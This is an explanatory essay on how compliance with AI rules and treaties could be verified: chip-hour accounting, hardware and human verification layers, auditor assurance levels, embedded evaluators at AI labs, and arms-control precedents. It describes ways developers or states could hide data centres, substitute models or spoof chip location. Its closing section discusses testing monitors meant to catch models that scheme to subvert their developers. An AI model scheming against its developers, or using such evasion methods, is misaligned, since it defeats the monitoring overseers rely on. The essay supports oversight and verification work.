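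The procedural laws seem defensible as a first step, but only if someone can use the information they produce to write better limits. California's annual review won't do this by itself, because it covers only who has duties, not what those duties are. New York's office is better placed because it could require developers to publish the conditions of each test along with the result, without waiting for the legislature. Other evaluators could then try to repeat the test.

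## Who checks, with what access, and how much proof is enough

Most requirements are harder to check than New York's filing rule, and their wording largely determines what an inspector has to see. For a compute threshold, the inspector needs hardware and usage records, which show how many chips a developer has and what those chips have been running. For a capability threshold, the inspector needs access to the model. For a rule about conduct, the inspector needs documents and staff who can explain whether anyone follows them.

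Developers can mislead inspectors by leaving a data centre off their list, handing over a weaker model than the one they use, or keeping minutes of safety reviews that changed nothing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore gives inspectors four jobs. They have to confirm that developers produced their declared models and outputs as claimed, and that those models have the required properties, such as a test score below some limit. They also have to account for the use of all known data centres and establish that nobody has hidden others, or large scattered collections of chips. A capability test checks only the properties of the declared model, so a developer could pass it while running a more capable model in a data centre the inspectors don't know about.

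### Accounting for chip-hours

Scher and Thiergart describe how inspectors could check a compute threshold. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did. Inspectors check the register by rerunning some of the work in another data centre that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

Take a data centre with 16,000 H100 chips over 90 days:

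16,000 × 24 × 90 = 34.6 million chip-hours

At 40% of its peak speed, one chip performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours and a run of 10^24 takes about 0.7 million. Inspectors have to account for about 80% of the data centre's chip-hours to rule out the larger run, and 98% to rule out the smaller one. A lower threshold therefore means looking into nearly everything else the data centre does, including commercial and perhaps military work.

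A developer could also spread a run over several sites or quarters, and the unexplained hours would then add up. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of around 5,000 chips might train a large model together, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres too.

### What inspectors can check now

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations on its own. The proposal covers only activity that uses thousands of advanced chips for months.

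| Layer | How it works | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip records traces of its own activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared use | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Instruments measure power use, and trusted computers rerun part of the declared work | Someone has to build the sensors and probably the trusted computers |
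| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in private | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Depends on how well staff can lie |
| National intelligence | Governments spy on each other | Outsiders can't easily check the findings |

The three layers that rely on people could start soonest. If each independently caught half of all violations, together they would catch 87.5%. But a small, loyal team could evade both whistleblower programmes and interviews, so the real figure would probably be lower.

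Physical inspection needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Remote checks need more work. A chip could show roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world. If a server receives a reply within two milliseconds of sending its signal, the reply can't have come from more than 300 km away. However, anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could have another device answer in its place.

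A capability rule also needs a check that the model tested is the model in use. Some recent chips allow confidential computing, in which a protected part of the hardware runs only code that both sides have approved. An evaluator could use it to test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the questions to the developer. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand attacks by a determined state, and add that authenticating the model does not improve a poor test.

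In *Verification for International AI Governance*, written for the University of Oxford's programme on AI governance, Harack, Trager and colleagues assess whole families of agreements. Assuming that developers can train models across many sites with little loss of efficiency, they judge that states can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. One way would combine special monitoring hardware in data centres with a jointly verified data centre for confidential analysis. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect verification to improve only from "very limited" to "limited".

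Other experts are less confident about the hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports estimates for hardware checks between states ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The board considers some other facts verifiable today or soon, including the amount and location of computing power and whether a developer followed its safety testing protocol. Several people worked on more than one of the main proposals, so agreement between these documents is weaker support than it appears. Miles Brundage helped write both the six-layer scheme and the Oxford report, and Scher also worked on the Oxford report.

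### How much an auditor can vouch for

Outside auditors are the most likely to check compliance with rules about conduct. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit.

| Level | Typical length | Access | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and some internal information about it | Possible now |
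| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems, samples of training logs, records of decisions and computing use, staff interviews | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, with authority to examine any concern | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance | Not yet feasible |

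At the two lower levels, auditors can find mistakes but are less likely to detect deliberate deception. Only AAL-4 aims for what Brundage and colleagues call "treaty-grade" confirmation. An audit good enough for a company's insurer might therefore be of little use to a rival government.

More access matters partly because an auditor's correct conclusions about one system may not apply to the rest of the company. A developer may control its public product well but give an internal research model far broader permissions, or it may secure its public interface but store its model weights insecurely. A law that requires an audit, as Illinois's does, should therefore require the auditor to state which systems the audit covered and how deeply it examined them.

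### Access by law and by invitation

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use Article 92 of the AI Act to test a general-purpose model without the developer's invitation. It can do so when the documents a developer provides don't settle whether that developer complies, or to investigate systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel. It may demand access through the developer's interface or other technical means, including source code, and may appoint independent experts to run the tests. It can fine a developer that refuses access. The article doesn't specify what result counts as a pass, so the Commission would still have to justify what a test result shows about compliance.

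In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing couldn't have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

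The two companies and the evaluators soon disagreed about publication. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". As of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications, according to *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express based on unnamed sources. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

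On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started work with employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. For an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR had worked from internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. The new arrangement gives METR more access, but is probably closest to AAL-2, because an AAL-3 auditor could also examine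 the model architecture.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, for example, needs approval to publish. Anthropic also pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators had argued against significant business ties of this kind.

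OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces many of the terms. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. They can, however, report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* (UA.News), which relays a TechCrunch story, adds that OpenAI may withhold information for security or commercial reasons but not merely because it is unfavourable.

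Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the main criticism, that assessors get less access than OpenAI promised. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access", but Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The critics are right about the pledge, since most employees can talk to colleagues without approval. Mowshowitz agrees but still welcomes the programme, because nobody forced OpenAI to start it and he thinks well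 of the assessors it chose.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the assessments as support for its commitments under the White House accord. It also reports that California sued OpenAI that week, and that the attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit is a slow way to check compliance, but a court can force a company to produce records that an invited assessor can only request.

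### Who inspected under earlier treaties

Evidence about who inspects whom also comes from a two-day online research event that Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre held in April 2026. About 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and students analysed the centre's database of agreements from 1959 to 2015.

*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, classifies 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. In agreements between two states, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms, or 95%. In agreements among more states, the parties inspected each other in 53% of mechanisms, a body created by the treaty carried out 26%, and an existing outside body carried out the rest. Both kinds of body together were responsible for 21% of all mechanisms, but for 9 of the 13 that provided for challenge inspections, which follow a suspicion of cheating.

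Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33 treaties in the same database and find that institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. They recommend a new international inspectorate for AI that would monitor computing continuously and automatically start an inspection when readings are unusual. They want automatic triggers because states tend not to demand a challenge inspection when the suspect has a powerful protector. Staffing could be difficult, since they put inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior AI engineers' pay at $500,000 to $3 million.

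Chennery and colleagues would have governments oversee AI laboratories first and build an international body later. That may be sensible, but the treaty figures are weak evidence for it, because states that inspect each other can both retaliate, while a laboratory doesn't inspect its government.

Wan, Miars and colleagues asked in *Trust but Quantify* whether more dangerous weapons get stricter verification. They scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features, including the number of mechanisms, the depth of access and whether inspections start automatically.

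| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I (US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons) | 58.69 |
| 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles | 53.74 |
| 2015 Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones, with many exceptions. Wan and colleagues attribute the strongest verification to political symmetry between the parties. That explanation fits the American and Soviet treaties but not the Iran deal, in which six major powers faced one weaker state.

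The scores also depend on weights that the team chose, and the team provides a tool for changing them. The Antarctic Treaty scores near the bottom even though it allows the states with inspection rights to visit any station at any time, so the score can miss strong access rights. All the Uppsala figures describe provisions in treaty texts, so they don't show which inspectors caught more violations. Thirteen challenge mechanisms are also too few to support a firm rule about who should investigate suspected cheating.

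### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Inspectors who see enough to confirm that a rival is complying with an arms control agreement may also learn things that would help their own government in a war. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this trade-off to explain why arms control is rare, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026). The problem is worst when outsiders can't monitor from a distance and the same building houses permitted and forbidden work. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognize, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons.

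AI data centres fall between the two. They are easy to see, but checking what they compute may reveal how fast a country can mobilize its chips, which sites do national security work and how a company organizes its training.

Daley, who is chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, considers a possible agreement between the United States and China. Each would declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it. One might expect better monitoring technology to make such a deal easier. Daley argues that it can do the opposite, which a simple formula helps to explain:

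room for agreement = most access the inspected side will allow − least access the inspecting side needs

Better analysis software can make an inspection deal impossible. Suppose inspectors need 40 records a month and the inspected side will hand over up to 50. Better software then lets inspectors reach the same confidence with 30 records, but it can also infer a company's development schedule from them. The inspected side will now hand over only 20, so no deal is possible. Stored records add to the worry, because a rival can analyse them again five years later with the tools available then.

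Daley expects a self-reinforcing cycle. Governments that fear spying restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more access.

Harack and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from the Cold War, when new ways to verify missiles widened the range of possible agreements and helped make the 1987 missile treaty possible. Daley gives no case in which better monitoring technology caused an agreement to fail, so that effect is plausible but unproven. The effect also matters only if both sides want a deal. As Daley concedes, a country that expected a lasting advantage from its lead in AI would have little reason to give its rival any warning.

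### Whether a narrower question helps

Inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty had to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts built a detector that distinguished them by the neutrons coming from their warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that AI has no comparable physical measurement that would reveal harmful behaviour in advance. The detector still suggests that inspections can limit spying by using instruments that report only the fact inspectors need.

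The idea carries over to AI quite well for some rules. If a rule depends on whether a model completes a named hacking exercise in at least half of its runs, approved code on protected hardware can report only the score. Checking whether a model is "dangerous" requires giving an evaluator freedom to try anything, and perhaps access to the weights as well. A drafter who replaces a vague standard with a specific test can therefore reduce how much the inspected side has to reveal.

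The benefit is smaller for a compute threshold. "Did any run exceed 10^25 FLOP?" has a one-word answer, but inspectors need evidence about most of the data centre's chip-hours to trust it. Automated equipment could examine that evidence and release only the answer, if both sides trust the equipment. Even then, a long series of answers might reveal how often a laboratory runs large experiments. Daley wants monitoring systems to be "filterable", meaning that the inspected side can verify what the systems collected, kept and disclosed. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley calls it "conjecture" whether anyone could do the same for large-scale computing against a hostile state.

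Narrow questions also don't help inspectors find undeclared data centres, and they limit what inspectors may discover by accident. OpenAI restricts Apollo's access to agreed claims, models and periods. Von Arx thinks open conversations with employees matter because they help outside researchers see their own blind spots. Drafters could combine narrow routine checks with a right to broader access when specific evidence suggests a violation, as Daley's imagined agreement does.

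### Three inspections or seven

Even good access leaves some doubt, and someone has to decide how much is tolerable. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban needed inspections on the ground. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven.

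An invented example shows what that difference could mean. Suppose instruments record 50 suspicious tremors in a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. The chance of visiting at least one test site is

1 − (chance that every visit is to an earthquake)

The chance of exposing a test is about 28% with three visits and about 55% with seven. If only one of the 50 tremors was a test, the chances fall to 6% and 14%. Real inspectors would choose better than at random, but a government could not calculate whether a 28% chance of exposure would deter its rival, or whether a few undetected tests would matter. Daley describes both numbers of visits as political judgements. The two governments also disagreed about other points, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

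Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification, in which technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable standards but doesn't determine which one to use. In the American debate over a test ban, both sides could cite real science. Opponents stressed that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a very large cavity. Supporters stressed how difficult this would be and what would follow if the cheating came to light. An opponent who treats every imaginable method of cheating as a fatal objection can make any agreement look unverifiable.

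Negotiators of an AI treaty would similarly have to decide how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect, with what probability and how soon. Detecting a run is of limited use once the developer has copied the finished model. Daley suggests that technical experts from both sides test detection methods together before governments commit to positions. A group of scientists did this for nuclear testing, and negotiators used its work in the 1996 test ban treaty, but the group took two decades.

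### Who has to prove compliance

Putting the burden of proof on developers makes sense when they hold the records, and it gives them a reason to keep good ones. But it can punish innocent developers, because alarms are often false when violations are rare. If one of 1,000 declared training runs breaks a rule, and a monitor flags 90% of violations and 1% of legal runs, it will flag about ten legal runs. A flagged run then has only about a one in twelve chance of being the illegal one.

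If inspectors carry the burden of proof, those ten developers are safer, but the guilty one may escape by losing its logs. A treaty can reduce that risk by requiring cooperation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that inspectors could presume a violation when a party refuses access, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, and that a treaty could make the refusal a breach.

The burden of proof can fall on different sides for different questions. It is reasonable to make a developer prove what its declared chips did, since only the developer has the full records. But a government can't prove that it has no hidden data centre, just as Iraq couldn't prove that it had no anthrax, so inspectors should have to produce specific evidence of one before demanding an explanation.

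Apollo's plan for OpenAI places the burden on the developer. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently to continue development safely:

- training did not reward the model for subverting its developers
- strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so
- the model never attempted it during internal use
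- monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt

In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the evaluator's task is to verify or falsify such claims. One log entry could disprove the claim about internal use, but proving it would require monitors that had missed nothing. An easier version to prove would state that monitors covered all internal use in a given period, detected at least 95% of deliberately planted attempts, and found no real ones. To support the 95% figure with 95% confidence, the monitors would have to catch 59 planted attempts out of 59. METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitors. This assessment could supply some of the evidence if the planted attempts resemble what a real model would try.
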